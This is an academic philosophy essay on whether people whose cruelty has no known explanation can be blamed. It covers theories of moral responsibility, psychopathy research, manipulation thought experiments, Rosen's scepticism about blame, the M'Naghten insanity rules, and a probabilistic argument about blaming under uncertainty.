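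Levy has a stronger objection, which concerns changes of character. Scanlon holds that if illness or brain damage changes someone's attitudes temporarily, we should not attribute the new attitudes to him, but that we should if the change is permanent and he doesn't reject them. Suppose that on Sunday a neuroscientist secretly makes a kind man cruel by removing some of his brain tissue, which she keeps in her fridge. On Scanlon's rule, whether the man is to blame for what he does on Monday depends on whether she puts the tissue back on Tuesday, and so perhaps on whether the fridge breaks down overnight. Blame can't depend on later events in this way. An attributionist could drop the rule and blame the man for whatever attitudes he has at the time, but that would mean blaming him for cruelty the neuroscientist had just given him.

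Attributionists are right that an agent can express contempt without being able to appreciate what is wrong with it, but it doesn't follow that the contempt is enough for every kind of blame.

### Blameworthy in one sense only

Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability allows a middle position, and in 2011 he applied it to people with severe moral impairments. He accepted that they can do the kind of wrong that blame responds to, but thought their impairment might undermine their accountability. JoJo's cruelty would then be a real moral fault, and people could condemn him for it, but they could not fairly demand that he answer for it as they could with someone who grasped moral reasons.

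David Shoemaker distinguishes three forms of responsibility. He agrees that attributability concerns an agent's character, but he takes accountability to concern the agent's regard for other people. He adds answerability, which concerns the agent's judgments about what is worth doing. On this view, a man can be cruel, and deserve contempt for it, without being a proper target of the anger people feel when someone disregards them. Shoemaker thinks this anger responds to disrespect, which requires some ability to understand the norms one is violating.

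These philosophers all agree that JoJo is cruel, but their dispute is more than verbal because they disagree about how the prisoner may respond to him. Watson and Shoemaker would say that the prisoner may despise JoJo but has no proper grounds for demanding remorse. Talbert would say that the prisoner's resentment is entirely appropriate. Levy would agree that JoJo is a bad man, but would say that judging him to be bad isn't blaming him.

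Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, proposes another division and applies it to people like Martin. In her view, ordinary blame is for people who know at some level that they are doing wrong. Someone who is sincerely ignorant of morality can deserve only what she calls objective blame, in which we condemn him for what he is and withdraw from him, without expecting him to make amends. In an example she takes from Gideon Rosen, a man called Kleinbart upsets his wife by telling a story at a dinner party. He doesn't notice her distress because he doesn't care very much about her, although he knows this and tries hard to make up for it. Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame Kleinbart, since he has never knowingly done anything wrong. Mason replies that his wife can blame him in the objective way, simply for being a husband who does not love her.

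Mason calls people "moral outliers" if they do appalling things despite a normal background. She considers those who sincerely think such things permissible the purest example of objective blameworthiness, although she supposes that they lack a moral capacity. This makes her closer to the attributionists than to Wolf. But she adds that our blame would weaken, as it does when we learn of a terrible childhood, if scientists discovered that a genetic mutation or a reaction to some protein had made the outliers as they are. She writes that the blame "remains in full force" so long as the badness is unexplained.

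This probably describes accurately how many people react, and it fits the experiment in which the Tom from New Orleans got nearly the highest possible blame score. It is harder to accept as an account of what such people deserve, since finding a mutation would not change how blameworthy Martin had been all along. Mason could say that a cause lessens blame only if it is damage, but then full blame for an unexplained killer can only be provisional, because nobody yet knows whether damage made him kill.

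### What psychopaths understand

When philosophers imagine an intelligent person who can't grasp moral reasons, they most often have psychopaths in mind. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The capacity view exempts psychopaths from blame if they can't understand morality, and whether they can is partly a question for psychologists.

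Much of the argument concerns a test first designed for children, in which a researcher describes acts and asks whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three say talking in class would be all right if the teacher permitted it, but hitting someone would not. They seem to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

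In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that a small group of psychopaths in custody failed to make this distinction. Many philosophers took this to show that psychopaths see the rule against hurting people as no different from the rule against parking on a double yellow line. But if the psychopaths had thought that all rules were conventions, they should have said that hitting people would be fine with permission. Instead they tended to say that everything on the list would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested, plausibly, that they were trying to look reformed. But if they were giving the answers they thought would help them get out, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

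*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) reports an attempt to remove this incentive. The researchers gave a version of the test to 109 imprisoned offenders who varied in psychopathy, and told them that exactly half of the acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so that condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others. More intelligent offenders did better, and those with more severe emotional deficits did worse. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

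Levy thinks the new instructions overcorrected by changing the question from what the offenders themselves thought wrong to what most people would think wrong. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without believing that any of them is wrong, and a clever psychopath might do the same. Telling the offenders how many acts belonged in each group also made the test easier. Levy mentions a study by Dolan and Fullam that fits his interpretation. In it, adolescent offenders high in psychopathy could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, but could not reliably use the idea that some acts are wrong whatever the authorities say.

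The test is also a rather crude measure of moral understanding. A boxer can permit his opponent to punch him, yet the rule against punching people is surely a moral one. Pinching someone hurts her, but it is probably less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Someone who gave unusual answers about such cases might simply have thought carefully about them.

In the best-known of the other tests, participants decide whether to kill one person to save several. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave such dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and found much the same pattern of answers in each group. They concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. This is close to McKenna's view of Harris, although giving the usual answer to such a dilemma shows less understanding than Harris needed for his jokes.

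*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used these dilemmas, and others measured how people justify their moral decisions. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, which means that differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the differences in people's answers. The correlation was 0.03 in the unpublished studies, so even the overall figure may be too high.

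These results make it unlikely that psychopaths have a severe, general inability to make moral judgments, but they are weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of participants. Only about one participant in ten came from a forensic or psychiatric setting. Most were students or members of the public, and few of them can have been much like Harris. The effect did not differ significantly between the types of sample, but there were too few studies to detect a modest difference. Also, a person who would kill one to save five may be a utilitarian, and philosophers who give that answer don't usually lack moral understanding.

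A smaller analysis by the same team, covering people's ratings of which considerations matter when they judge right and wrong, is more suggestive. More psychopathic people gave less weight to most considerations. The correlation was strongest for harm, at −0.26, though not significantly stronger than for the rest. This could mean that they can't see why harm matters, or that they see it and don't care. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate these possibilities by asking some participants what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ from others in both respects.

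So most psychopaths probably know which acts other people consider seriously wrong. On the capacity view, they can be blamed only if they can also see that their victim's pain is a reason to stop, which is harder to test.

### Knowing the rules and feeling their force

Russell argues that nobody can fully grasp moral reasons without the capacity for moral feeling. He imagines a woman, Jill, who has never felt fear. She is intelligent and can list the things that might kill her, but danger doesn't stand out for her as it does for other people. He also imagines Jack, who has never felt guilt or resentment. Jack can follow moral rules and predict how people will react when he breaks them, but he can't feel that their anger is deserved. Russell thinks Jack is not fully responsible, but he doesn't think Jack is comparable to an infant or an animal either.

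Jack plausibly finds it harder than most people to behave well, and this might lessen his blame. But Jill's case shows how much a person can do without the usual feeling. If she walks across a busy road with a child because she can't be bothered to wait, nobody will accept her lack of fear as an excuse, because she knew that a car could kill the child. Jack likewise knows that a punch hurts, and if he can hold back when his job depends on it, as Frank could, we need some further reason to think he can't do so for the other person's sake.

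In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame because there are limits on what they can intend. Suppose that a psychopath lives in a slave-owning society and doesn't bother to join the hunt for an escaped slave. He has broken a rule that his neighbours regard as moral, but nobody now would blame him. Levy says that breaking a genuine moral rule looks the same to the psychopath, so his ignorance should excuse him then too. An attributionist will answer that the psychopath can see a difference between staying at home and harming someone he knows is screaming.

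Levy's other argument starts from the trouble some psychopaths seem to have in imagining their own past and future. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he wasn't qualified for any of them. Levy thinks that someone who can't see his own life as a continuing project may not understand what he takes away when he kills someone. Another psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

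If this man really couldn't tell the difference between a person and a bug, it would be strange to be as angry with him as with someone who could. But the remark also expresses contempt, and he may have said it because he liked how it sounded. Levy accepts that his argument applies less well to psychopaths who can carry out long-term plans. It would not excuse Martin, who kept a steady job and hid his murders for years.

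### When the agent understands but nobody can explain him

Suppose that Martin understands moral reasons as well as anyone. When a drunk driver killed his neighbour's daughter, he sat with the neighbour for hours, was furious with the driver, and meant what he said about the life she had lost. He also killed several strangers, and nobody can explain why.

Attributionists would blame him without knowing more about his capacities, since the killings show what he thought his victims' lives were worth. They would blame him even if he had understood no moral reasons, although they might think worse of him because he did. Mason would assign him ordinary blame rather than objective blame, because he knew he was doing wrong. On Levy's account, too, he is more to blame than a psychopath who sees people as bugs, since he set aside reasons he understood.

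Wolf, Wallace, Fischer and Ravizza would say that his understanding removes the defence JoJo had. Watson and Shoemaker could hold him accountable as well as despise him. But all of them would have to exempt him, despite his sympathy for his neighbour, if he couldn't act on what he understood. None of them treats the lack of an explanation as grounds for exemption in itself.

The lack of a known explanation makes Fischer and Ravizza's test harder to apply. They ask whether the mechanism that actually produced the killings was responsive to reasons, and nobody knows what that mechanism was. Martin may have killed through the same sort of deliberation he used when he comforted his neighbour, or some quite different process may have taken over. Brink and Nelkin avoid this difficulty by asking about the agent's capacities instead of the mechanism's. On their view, Martin's behaviour towards his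 neighbour counts directly in favour of holding him responsible.

But there is good reason to care about the mechanism. Nobody should blame a gentle man for hitting his wife in his sleep, even though he can respond to moral reasons when he is awake. Martin's defender would have to argue that the killings were more like that blow than like his ordinary decisions. That is very hard to believe of a man who chose his victims, waited until they were alone and went to work the next morning.

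## Does it matter how the agent came to be that way?

Suppose that Martin could respond to moral reasons on the day of each killing. He might still protest that he never chose to be cruel, and that nobody knows where his cruelty came from. Whether this helps him depends on whether an agent's past matters to blame in its own right. If only his capacities at the time count, his unknown history doesn't affect how blameworthy he is, although it may make those capacities harder to judge. If his history counts as well, the people who blame him lack information they need.

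As Agule explains, John Martin Fischer's contrast between two kinds of property illustrates the choice. A man's weight depends only on how he is now, but red, sore skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Historicists think being responsible is partly like being sunburnt, while ahistoricists think it is more like having a certain weight.

### The past as a cause and as evidence

Agule defends ahistoricism in his dissertation, and David Brink has argued for a similar view. According to Agule, someone is responsible for an act if and only if he was able to recognise reasons and act on them at the time. The past matters only because it can affect those abilities or be evidence about them. If Alan's parents damaged his ability to see why other people matter, he is less to blame, but he would have the same excuse if he had been born that way. Since these abilities come in degrees, an ahistoricist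 can say that Alan is partly to blame.

This agrees with Holton's objection that how Harris became cruel seems irrelevant to whether others can communicate with him now. Frankfurt, who has a different theory of responsibility, made the same point more rudely: "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig." He made an exception for someone who is a pig against his will.

Drunkenness is an awkward case for ahistoricists. In June 1954 Elie Joseph Arsenault shot his friend Harriet Hinckley dead in Maine, after they had shared 11 pints of liquor over several days and taken barbiturates. He remembered almost nothing. He probably couldn't respond to reasons when he fired, but hardly anyone would excuse him. Many philosophers trace his responsibility for the killing back to his decision to get drunk, which makes his past matter. Agule would instead blame him for getting so drunk,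 and for the results he could have foreseen. Agule points out that people sometimes incapacitate themselves for good reasons. Nobody would blame a patient who chose to take a sedative before an operation and then hit a nurse while groggy.

On Agule's view, then, the mystery about Martin's past is only a gap in the evidence. The gap isn't large, because what people know of his life suggests that his capacities developed normally.

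### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza think that such capacities are not enough, because somebody might have brainwashed the agent into acting as he does. They also require the process behind an act to be the agent's own, and they think he makes it his own by taking responsibility for it. According to Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, this requires the agent to see that his choices have effects in the world and to see himself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes. He must also have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, based on his own evidence.

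Children normally do this through moral education. A boy who punches his sister sees that she cries because of what he did, and his parents' anger teaches him that people will hold such things against him. Agule notes that Harris, whose parents abused and neglected him, plausibly never had the chance to learn this. Still, Harris told his sister that he'd had his chance and had taken the road to hell, which sounds as if he accepted that others could blame him. He said it after the murders, so it is weak evidence of how he saw himself in 1978.

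Martin meets the requirement much more easily. He was furious with the drunk driver who killed his neighbour's daughter, so he clearly thinks that people are accountable for what they do, and he presumably learned this at home. If he decided to kill by deliberating as he did in the rest of his life, that deliberation was his own. Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires him to have learned that others may hold him to account, but it doesn't require anyone to know how he became cruel.

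Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a responsible agent see himself as a fair target of resentment is doubtful. Suppose a rich man's son grows up believing that nobody is entitled to criticise him, and he runs over a cyclist because he won't slow down. He doesn't meet the requirement, so he seems to escape blame because he is arrogant. Agule argues that Fischer and Ravizza have confused whether someone will listen to a complaint with whether he is responsible for what he did.

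Mele questions whether it matters how the agent acquired these beliefs. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has concluded from philosophy that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief in him. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. It would be odd to deny him that credit because his belief came from surgeons.

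### Plum and the neuroscientists

The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks history matters so much that nobody is ever to blame in the way people ordinarily suppose. In his view, a person would have to be the ultimate source of what he does, and nobody is. His argument uses four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a woman called White for personal advantage. In each story Plum can understand moral reasons and govern his behaviour by them, and he would have let White live if killing her had threatened to cost him enough. The stories differ only in what causes him to decide as he does:

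1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a kind of radio. Just before he considers what to do, they press a button that makes him reason selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
2. The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, and he reasons in the same way as a result.
3. The society in which Plum grew up determined his character, and he again reasons in that way.
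4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1, because something beyond his control determined his decision. He finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He has also argued that people would lack the control needed for responsibility even if determinism were false.

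One can resist this argument by accepting that Plum is to blame even in Case 1, as McKenna does, or by arguing that the cases differ, as Fischer does. Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1, because the process that the neuroscientists have just set off is not Plum's own, but not in Case 2, where they interfered only at the start. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, concedes that he had neglected this part of Fischer's theory.

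Fischer's reply is reasonable. In Case 1, somebody interferes moments before Plum decides, so it is natural to doubt that the decision is really his. We have much less reason to doubt this if he has spent 40 years living with his character and learning what others think of it.

But an argument by Galen Strawson, which involves no neuroscientists, can also support Pereboom's conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people choose what seems to them worth choosing, so to be ultimately responsible for a choice, they would have to be responsible for its seeming worthwhile. That would require an earlier choice about what sort of person to be, which would raise the same problem. Only someone who had created himself could escape the regress. A common reply is that this sets the standard for responsibility too high, since nobody could meet it.

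If Pereboom and Galen Strawson are right, Martin is not to blame, but neither is the woman who poisons her uncle for his money. So on their view, whether Martin's history is known makes no difference to whether he is to blame.

### People changed overnight or created in an instant

Mele also thinks history matters, but only in a limited way. His best-known example concerns Beth, an exceptionally sweet person who is largely responsible for her own sweetness. While she is asleep, psychologists erase her values and replace them with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, and she kills him. Chuck made himself cruel by torturing animals when he was young, although he found it distasteful at first. Mele thinks Chuck is responsible for his killings but Beth is not responsible for hers.

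Mele explains the difference by Beth's history. For years her values had ruled out even a desire to kill, and she was responsible for having those values. The psychologists then suddenly reversed them without her consent. Now she either can't bring herself to spare George, or could do so only because of values that the psychologists gave her. Mele holds that someone with all these features in her past is not responsible for what she does next.

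Mele doesn't think outside interference always excuses an agent. De Marco (2022) describes Mele's example of Carl in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, but a manipulator gives him an urge for a snack about once a day by flashing hidden messages at him. Carl can always resist, and gives in about 5% of the time. He is still responsible for eating those snacks, just as he would be if the urges were his own.

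Agule is inclined to blame Beth, since she could have resisted her new desire but indulged it. He suggests several reasons why others are reluctant to blame her. A desire strong enough to make a gentle woman commit murder may be too strong to resist, in which case she lacks the ordinary capacities. People also feel sorry for her and angry with the psychologists. And they may be bad at judging such strange cases. Agule cites an experiment by Chandra Sripada in which a story about manipulation made people think the agent less free only to the extent that it made them think his mind was damaged.

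These explanations probably account for many people's reactions, but Beth's friends could still say that the woman who killed George wasn't really Beth, because she had lost the good character she had built herself. As far as anyone knows, Martin never had such a character to lose, so even if Mele is right about Beth, his condition doesn't excuse Martin.

Mele requires only that an agent's past not contain a certain kind of event, so an agent with no past can meet the requirement. He takes this cautious position to allow for agents who come into existence fully formed, such as Athena, who appears by magic as an adult with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values. Mele isn't sure such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

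Mele is undecided about "minutelings", human bodies that technicians grow unconscious for years and then give a copy of an ordinary adult's mind, including false memories. A minuteling lives for no more than a minute. Suppose one wakes next to a crying baby and hurts it because the noise annoys him. He believes that people may fairly blame him, but he got that belief from the copied mind instead of learning it, so Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to excusing him. Yet he understands what he is doing exactly as well as the original man would. Mele suggests that such stories are confusing because they combine an adult's crime with a child's situation. The first act a real person is responsible for is usually trivial, such as helping a friend find his shoes.

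Real killers all have a past, but the difference between these conditions could matter when nobody knows what that past was. Suppose the police arrest a man for murder, and he has no papers and remembers nothing before last year. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, people who blame him are assuming that he learned in the ordinary way to see himself as answerable. If Mele is right, they are assuming only that nobody recently reversed his values. Both assumptions are reasonable, because people almost always acquire a moral outlook by growing up among other people, and nobody can yet reverse a person's values as the psychologists reversed Beth's.

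### Cruelty that arises by chance

In all these stories, we could discover something about where the agent's values came from. A case described by Xiaofei Liu, and discussed by De Marco, comes closer to pure chance. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed the machine or controls it. The signals shape his character and reasoning, but he happens to think much like an ordinary person, and he kills White.

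Liu thinks Plum is responsible, because Plum doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on the details of the case. If the signals had suddenly turned a man who could never have wanted to kill into one who did, Mele's condition would excuse him, even though nobody had manipulated him. But many ordinary influences also change people's attitudes without their control, and people can still be responsible for acting on those attitudes, as Carl is.

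The random signals are still a cause, and an investigator with the right equipment could find them. To remove the cause altogether, suppose that an event in Martin's brain, which nothing caused, left him indifferent to strangers' lives. His indifference would then work through his brain like any other attitude, so there would be a mechanism to find but no explanation of how he came to have it. Nobody could establish this about a real person, but the example is still useful. It involves no hidden cause, so the hidden-cause argument can't be used to exempt this Martin.

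Now suppose that a virus left another man, Simon, with the same indifference, and that he and Martin are equally able to respond to moral reasons. If a hidden cause were enough to exempt someone, Simon would be exempt and Martin would be fully to blame. That is very hard to believe, because Martin did no more to bring about the chance event than Simon did to catch the virus. Ahistoricists give the simplest account, that both men are equally to blame because they had the same capacities when they killed.

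Historicists would want to know when the event happened. If it happened in infancy, Martin grew up with his indifference and learned that others would hold him responsible for acting on it, so Fischer and Ravizza could still say that his decisions were his own. McKenna has argued that the values any child starts with are "just dumb luck". On that view, starting with bad values by chance is no more of an excuse than getting them from one's parents.

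If the event happened when Martin was a gentle man of 30, he was much more like Beth. Mele's condition might then excuse the first killing, but it would be a weaker defence for later ones, because it applies only to a very recent change. By the third year Martin would have known for a long time what he had become, and could have told a doctor. He might reply that his new values gave him no wish to change, but anyone who is content to be cruel, including Chuck, also lacks that wish.

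Pereboom would excuse Martin no matter when the event in his brain happened, because Martin has no more control over chance than over neuroscientists. Some philosophers think that chance can help make people responsible. Robert Kane, for instance, thinks people can shape their own characters when they are torn between two courses and nothing determines which they choose, because they will be choosing for their own reasons either way. But the event in Martin's brain was not a choice, and he had no reasons for it. Theories that leave room for chance may also still face the problem of manipulation. *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* describes a manipulated agent who meets the conditions of various theories, like Kane's, that say responsibility requires determinism to be false.

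### Blame without sympathy

Someone who accepts that Alan and Martin had the same capacities may still find Martin much easier to blame. Agule's account of sympathy explains why. He thinks that blaming someone, in the full sense, involves judging him guilty, being inclined to punish him, noticing signs of his ill will and overlooking possible excuses. Sympathising with someone means being inclined to help him, noticing his suffering and overlooking his part in it.

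The inclinations to blame and to sympathise compete for attention and also conflict directly. Suppose Alan writes from prison that he can't sleep. Someone who blames him will tend to see this as no more than he deserves, while someone who sympathises with him will see it as a pity, and it is hard to hold both views wholeheartedly at once. Agule argues that if Harris could respond to reasons, he was fully blameworthy, but that blaming him fully would still be wrong because it would leave too little room for the sympathy he was also due.

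Agule allows that the conflict between anger and sympathy is strongest when both feelings are active, and suggests that someone might be angry now and sympathetic later. One person could also be angry with Harris while another feels sorry for him. But none of this would make Harris less blameworthy.

Nobody knows of any suffering in Martin's past, so people have one less reason to feel sorry for him and hold back their blame. This doesn't make him more blameworthy than Alan. Similarly, if two tenants each owe £500 and one has just lost his wife, a decent landlord may give the widower another month to pay, but both tenants still owe the same amount.

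Martin may also have had an unhappy childhood that nobody knows about. If his parents seemed ordinary to the neighbours but were brutal at home, he deserves sympathy that nobody knows to give him. And if blame makes people overlook excuses, they are more likely to overlook Martin's than Alan's, because they have no sympathy for Martin to make them look again. A juror who feels sorry for Alan may read his medical report twice but only glance at Martin's, even if Martin's contains better evidence of an incapacity.

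## How should we treat a wrongdoer while the explanation is unknown?

People have to decide how to treat Martin long before anyone can explain why he killed. A philosopher can leave open whether he was able to respond to moral demands, but a judge has to sentence him, and his victims' families can hardly wait for scientists to understand his brain before they feel angry. They could wrongly blame a man who was incapable of responding to moral demands, or wrongly excuse one who was capable of it.

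### Rosen's case for suspending judgement

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks that people are almost never in a position to blame anyone with confidence. His argument, which he published in 2004, needs no assumptions about determinism or brain damage. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, sets it out in ten steps, which come down to seven:

1. A wrongdoer is to blame for an act either directly or because of something earlier for which he was directly to blame.
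2. He is directly to blame only if he knew at the time that he had most reason not to do it.
3. If he didn't know this, he is to blame only if his ignorance was his own fault.
4. It was his own fault only if he had knowingly failed to inform himself or to think properly about what he should do.
5. So he is to blame only if at some point he knowingly acted against his own better judgement.
6. Nobody can be confident that this happened in any particular case.
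7. So nobody can be confident that any particular person is to blame.

Suppose a doctor harms a patient because she doesn't know that a drug is dangerous. On Rosen's view, she is to blame only if she earlier neglected to read about the drug although she knew she ought to. He treats moral ignorance the same way. Surprisingly, this means that the reckless drinker in Watson's example may have an excuse, because she thinks another drink is worth it and so is mistaken about her reasons. The weak drinker, who has another drink although she thinks she shouldn't, is directly to blame.

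Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a case that is closer to Martin's. A woman, Bonnie, elbows aside a parent waiting in the rain with two children and takes their taxi. She later explains that she knew she had no right to it, but the family's interests didn't count for much. Rosen thinks this makes her ignorant, because she doesn't know how much other people matter. Her neurologist then reveals that a virus has recently rewired her brain. She can still reason about morality as well as anyone, but after carefully considering the arguments for caring about others, she finds them unconvincing. Rosen concludes that she isn't to blame, since her ignorance is not her fault. He suggests that the ordinary causes of bad character are like the virus, because people don't choose them and largely don't notice them.

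If Rosen is right, the gap in Martin's history is a serious obstacle to blaming him. Martin may have thought that strangers' lives mattered less than whatever he got from killing. He would then be ignorant in Rosen's sense, and people could blame him only if they knew that his ignorance was his own fault. Agule can treat the missing history as missing evidence about Martin's capacities, but for Rosen blame depends on the history itself.

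The doubtful part of this argument is the claim that not caring is a kind of ignorance, which Rosen himself calls "highly tendentious". A depressed man may know that his daughter's wedding matters and feel nothing about it. Martin was furious when a drunk driver killed his neighbour's daughter, so he may have known very well what a life was worth when he himself killed someone.

### Evidence that someone knew better

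FitzPatrick thinks step 6 is the weakest. Rosen defends it by pointing to failures that are easily mistaken for acting against one's judgement. In one, the agent talks himself into thinking the act is right. Eric Poehlman, a scientist who falsified data at the University of Vermont, told a court that doing so had come to seem right because the people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. In another, the agent knows better in general but doesn't have that knowledge in mind at the time.

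FitzPatrick replies that he often knows, even as he eats it, that he shouldn't be having a third helping of ice cream that week. Guilt is often good evidence that someone knows they are acting wrongly, because people who think they are acting well have nothing to feel guilty about. The evidence isn't perfect, since some people feel guilty about things they don't think are wrong. But if the woman who poisoned her uncle wept as she filled his glass, and had told a friend that she was about to do something unforgivable, it would be unreasonable to doubt that she knew she was doing wrong.

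This reply is less useful against Martin. He was calm, and nobody has found any sign that he felt guilty. His secrecy shows that he knew other people would object, but not that he agreed with them. If people accept only FitzPatrick's reply, they can confidently blame the poisoner but not Martin, simply because it is easier to tell what she was thinking.

FitzPatrick also rejects step 4. He thinks ignorance can be a person's own fault if it comes from exercising vices such as arrogance or laziness, and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better, given their abilities and opportunities. His example is Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who dismisses every argument against what he does. Mason objects that if Potter really has no idea that he ought to listen, it is unclear in what sense he could be expected to listen. She thinks it is simpler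 to blame him for being vicious.

Michele Moody-Adams argues that much moral ignorance is partly deliberate. Mason illustrates this with a newspaper editor who tells his reporters to get the story and not to tell him if they are hacking phones. If Martin deliberately avoided learning his victims' names, he may have suspected that knowing their names would make killing them harder.

Others reject step 2. *Does moral ignorance exculpate* (2011), by Elizabeth Harman, separates Rosen's claim about what blame requires from his claim about what we can know. Harman thinks people can be blameworthy for a false moral belief even if they made no mistake in handling the evidence. According to the Japanese paper *知識と有責性*, Talbert replies to Rosen that blame depends on what someone's behaviour expresses rather than on what he knew. On this view, people already have most of the evidence they need about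 Martin.

These replies make Rosen's general scepticism hard to accept, but Martin's case is still one of those where it is most plausible. Even there, Rosen concludes only that people should suspend judgement, not that Martin has an excuse, and this is not much help to a jury.

### Who has to prove what in court

English criminal law deals with this kind of doubt by presuming that a defendant is sane. The modern rule comes from *M'Naghten's Case* in the House of Lords. In January 1843, Daniel M'Naghten fatally shot Edward Drummond in the back. Doctors, some of whom had never examined M'Naghten, testified that a delusion had left him unable to control himself or to see that his act was wrong. The jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. The House of Lords debated the verdict, then asked the judges to state the law.

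The judges answered that jurors should presume every defendant to be sane unless the defence clearly proves otherwise. It must prove that a disease of the mind had given him such a defect of reason that he did not know what he was doing, or did not know that it was wrong. English courts still use these M'Naghten rules. Mental Health Law Online's *M'Naghten's case* (2022) lists a 2022 Court of Appeal decision that cites them.

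The rules don't mention motive, so it seems to follow that a crime isn't excused just because it is unexplained. Martin's lawyer could point to the lack of a motive as a sign that something was wrong with him, but she would still have to prove that he had a disease and show what it had prevented him from knowing. Mr Justice Maule, one of the judges, gave his own answers and said that even when a man has delusions, it is not to be "inferred without proof" that they leave him unable to tell right from wrong.

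A known delusion may not be enough to excuse someone either. The judges considered a man who is sane apart from one delusion. If he kills someone he imagines is trying to kill him, he should escape punishment, as he would if the threat were real. But if he kills in revenge for an imaginary injury to his reputation, he is liable to punishment, because a real injury would not have justified the killing.

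Jurors must therefore acquit Martin if they have a reasonable doubt about whether he killed anyone, but they must convict him if they merely wonder whether he was sane. This makes practical sense because most defendants are sane, and Martin can submit to medical tests or describe his state of mind much more easily than the prosecution can prove that he has no disease. The opposite rule would also reward silence, since a killer who refused to explain himself would already have part of a defence, while one who admitted that he wanted his victim's money would go to prison.

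But the presumption is a way of reaching verdicts, and a juror who applies it learns nothing about Martin's mind. The M'Naghten rules also cover only half of moral responsiveness, because they test what a defendant knew but not whether he could act on it. Legal and medical writers have criticised the rules, and many American states have rejected them. A court could correctly convict Martin under these rules even if he was exempt from moral blame.

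### The chance of a hidden incapacity

Anyone deciding whether to blame Martin, and not just whether to convict him, has to estimate how likely it is that he was incapable of responding to morality. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million adults, or 1%, have a hidden incapacity that would exempt them from blame. Among the other 990,000, one in 10,000 does something extremely cruel for no known motive, which comes to 99 people. If such cruelty is 50 times as common among people with the incapacity, 50 of them do something of this kind. Fifty of the 149 wrongdoers therefore have the incapacity, so the chance that any given wrongdoer has it is about 34%.

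Now suppose such cruelty is only five times as common among people with the incapacity. Then five of them commit it, and the chance falls to five in 104, or about 5%.

Whether 34% or 5% is low enough to justify blame depends on how bad it is to blame someone wrongly compared with excusing him wrongly. Many people think wrongly blaming is worse. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and consider 11 wrongdoers who look alike, one of whom has the incapacity. If people blame all 11, they wrongly blame one, which is as bad as wrongly excusing ten. If they excuse all 11, they wrongly excuse ten. The two policies are therefore equally bad when the chance of an incapacity is one in 11, or about 9%, and blame is justified only below that figure. More generally, if blaming wrongly is *k* times as bad as excusing wrongly, the chance has to be below 1/(*k* + 1).

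So people should blame Martin if motiveless cruelty is five times as common among those with the incapacity, but not if it is 50 times as common, and the answer changes at just under ten times. Nobody has measured this ratio. To do so, researchers would need to know how many people have the incapacity and never hurt anyone, which they can't learn from studies that start from offenders, such as the one of 17 people who committed crimes after brain lesions. Nobody knows whether 1% is roughly the right proportion to start from, either. Someone who feels sure whether a man like Martin can respond to morality is probably relying on a guess about these numbers.

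Evidence about Martin himself could matter more than the ratio. Suppose that 40 of the 99 cruel people without the incapacity have gone out of their way to help a grieving neighbour, as Martin did, but only two of the 50 with it have. Then only two of the 42 who helped, about 5%, have the incapacity. Martin's help would therefore lower the chance that he is exempt far enough to justify blame, even on the assumption that made him look most likely to be exempt.

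### How sure people need to be

Some kinds of blame hurt more than others, but the calculation doesn't distinguish between them. If a victim's mother silently resents Martin and he turns out to have been incapable of responding to morality, she has hardly harmed him. She might reasonably resent him even if the chance that he was incapable were 34%. If the state executes him, the mistake is far worse. If it were a thousand times as bad as wrongly sparing him, that chance would have to be below about 0.1% to justify executing him.

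In *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model*, the philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that the state should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that offenders deserve to suffer before it punishes them on that ground, just as it has to prove that they committed the crime. He sets the standard this high because prison does so much damage. He doesn't think the state can meet it, because philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether anyone has the kind of free will that deserving to suffer would require.

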